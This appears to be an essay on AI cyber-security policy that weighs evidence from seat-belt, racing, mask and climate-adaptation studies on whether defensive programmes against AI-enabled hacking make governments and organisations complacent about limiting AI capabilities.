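The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of risk compensation in 1975. He used trends in US road deaths and economic and other data to estimate the effect of federal safety standards for cars. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident about, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) explains that Peltzman thought additional deaths outside cars had cancelled out the lives saved inside them. The summary of another version, Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), is more cautious and describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

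Later studies mostly found a much smaller effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the benefit of the safety devices was far larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) applied Peltzman's basic model to richer data and found little or no riskier driving. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data on seat belt use across the United States and found that belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. It found no significant support for Peltzman's theory.

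If seat belts make drivers reckless, deaths should rise among pedestrians and cyclists, whom belts do not protect. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) compared US states from 1983 to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths among people in vehicles, and in most of the analyses deaths outside vehicles did not change. But in three of the four analyses that gave more weight to more populous states, switching from a weaker law to a stronger one was associated with more deaths outside vehicles.

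*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from car safety to AI, says that seat belts and similar features can just as well lead to riskier behaviour. Most of the evidence on ordinary drivers does not support such a strong claim, though it may hold for racing drivers. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* describes a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, which found that compulsory head and neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but increased the number of accidents per race.

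Studies of face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic show how much the answer can depend on the method. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used location data from phones and other devices and found that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home under mask orders. But *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone wearing a mask, but in five of six field experiments they kept at least as much distance as without masks.

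### Does hearing about a remedy weaken support for prevention?

Climate research is closer to the claim about limiting the source of harm, but it uses different terms. Climate researchers use "mitigation" for cutting emissions, which corresponds to halting AI's capabilities. Mitigating AI hacking corresponds to *adaptation*, such as building flood defences. *Solar geoengineering*, or reflecting some sunlight to cool the planet, also leaves the cause in place.

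*Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship* (Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash, 2018) describes the concern that talk of adaptation makes climate change look more manageable and so crowds out efforts to cut emissions. *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico, Truelove and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments that found no evidence of this. In the first, learning about adaptation made political moderates rate climate change as a higher priority, but the second did not replicate that result.

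Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers. Some watched a video that presented planting extra crops to protect the soil as a way to adapt to climate change. These farmers supported the national policy on cutting farm emissions more than farmers who saw no video. A video presenting the same practice as a way to cut emissions had no significant effect on support. Neither video led more farmers to plant the crops, judging by applications for a government subsidy.

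*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reports the most careful of the geoengineering experiments. It split 2,284 Americans into three groups, which read about geoengineering, cutting emissions or an unrelated topic. Texts on other issues hid the study's purpose. Participants could give money they had earned in the study to climate charities, click on links to petitions and state their views on a carbon tax. Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect, and the sample was large enough that a sizeable effect would probably have shown up. However, very little money was at stake, less than 50 pence per person.

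In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) had 120 students play a game for real money in groups of three. Each player had 100 units per round and could spend some to reduce the group's losses from a coming disaster. After five rounds, some groups could also use a free but imperfect technological fix. Players in those groups then spent an average of 41.0 units on prevention, compared with 32.6 in groups without the fix.

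The researchers suggest that players spent more on prevention because they feared that someone else would overuse the fix, which did happen. That reason would not apply to patching, because nobody fears that others will patch too much.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite an American experiment in which reading about geoengineering did reduce support for cutting emissions, though the size of the drop depended on how geoengineering was described. Ford School's *Discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support* reports little or no effect for technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Overall, the climate studies give little reason to think that telling the public about better cyber defences would reduce its support for a slowdown. Hearing about these defences may even increase that support by reminding people of the danger.

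### Why developers and governments may react differently

These experiments tested how members of the public responded to a short text, a video or a game, but decisions about AI's growth depend on a few companies and governments, which have much more to gain from carrying on. Similarly, SRM360's *Facts and Myths* says powerful actors could see geoengineering as a reason to slow efforts to cut emissions, whatever the public thinks.

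AI developers resemble racing drivers more than commuters because they compete with each other, profit from going faster and employ experts to judge how much risk they can take. The racing study is probably a better guide to their behaviour than the seat belt studies, but it covers only one sport and one device. Racing drivers also bear much of the danger themselves, whereas most of the harm from criminals misusing a model falls on people outside the company that built it.

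Organisations defending their own networks are more like ordinary drivers. Leaving a flaw unpatched saves them only time and money, so the car studies give some reason to expect that new defensive tools will help more than they encourage carelessness. But Horne said in November that organisations had tolerated some vulnerabilities "for far too long", as Martin reported. That neglect began well before AI companies offered to help, so AI mitigation can't have started it.

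### Replies to the objection

Restrictions can also create a false sense of security. A company that heard in April that Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview might have put off fixing its software, even though unauthorised users already had access and OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks. The June directive against Anthropic carried a similar risk because it left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sale.

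People who say a halt is impossible may also be right rather than complacent. A RUSI commentary published after Mythos Preview's announcement cited similar work at OpenAI and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group, and concluded that the world faced a class of capability that was likely to spread, not a single model that someone could contain. It is less certain that a halt is impossible for capabilities that open-weight models don't yet have. The belief can also be partly self-fulfilling, since governments that consider an agreement impossible will not try to negotiate one.

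People who think a halt is impossible can still take the danger very seriously, as Ji and Lohn do. Complacency would show up as a lack of effort on both limits and defence.

Repeated warnings can make people pay less attention. In June the Five Eyes agencies spoke of a transformation within months, and in November Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Suppose a manager thinks an agency is equally likely to be a good forecaster, whose warnings come true 80 per cent of the time, or a poor one, whose warnings come true 20 per cent of the time. After one false warning, the manager should put the chance that the agency is a good forecaster at 20 per cent, and after two, at 6 per cent.

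Warnings about AI attacks are still worth giving, but they should be specific enough to check. The NCSC predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, so people can check whether it was right. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) quotes an open letter, with more than 100 signatories, that warns of a "limited window" to prepare. It is harder to hold anyone to a warning that vague.

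Warnings in 2026 also came with a lot of defensive work. NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) told organisations to prepare for patches that would correct decades of neglected problems in old software. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, though this may have been due more to the number of flaws AI was finding than to the warnings. Interest in limiting AI itself also grew, and the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace in September, five months after Glasswing began. This counts against a strong version of the objection but not a weaker one. Without the mitigation programmes, the same companies might have slowed down sooner or agreed to binding rules.

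### How to recognise complacency

Public figures that would settle the matter are scarce. Four measures would help, especially if someone tracked them over several years.

| Measure | Sign of complacency | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to install patches | It stays the same or grows while attackers get faster | An open-weight model built a Firefox exploit in as little as 12 hours, but Anthropic does not know how many people have installed patches for the flaws it reported |
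| Security budgets | Spending lags behind the threat | The NCSC wants much more investment, but that does not show whether spending is rising or falling |
| Government staffing | Agencies shrink while company programmes grow | CISA has lost about a third of its staff and plans more than 300 hires |
| Delayed laws | Politicians cite existing safeguards as a reason to wait | The main objections to a US slowdown have been competition with China and the cost to smaller companies |

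CISA's staffing is the most worrying of these figures. Axios reports that Trump's budget for the following year proposed cutting up to $707 million and 766 full-time jobs, about another quarter of the staff. Together with the earlier losses, these cuts would leave the agency with about half the staff it had at the start of 2025. The planned hiring would offset only part of this.

*The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that operators of critical infrastructure need to invest much more and use the help available. Low spending alone would not prove complacency, because a hospital may understand the danger but have no money. A better test would compare organisations that have Glasswing's tools with similar ones that do not. If the first group installed patches more slowly or cut its security staff, that would be good evidence that protection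 had made it complacent.

The reasons politicians give for delaying laws show more about whether mitigation has made them complacent than the length of the delay does. Mike Johnson, for example, cited China rather than safeguards when he objected to a moratorium. If he and other members start to argue that Congress can wait because companies' safeguards are working, the complacency objection will have much stronger support.
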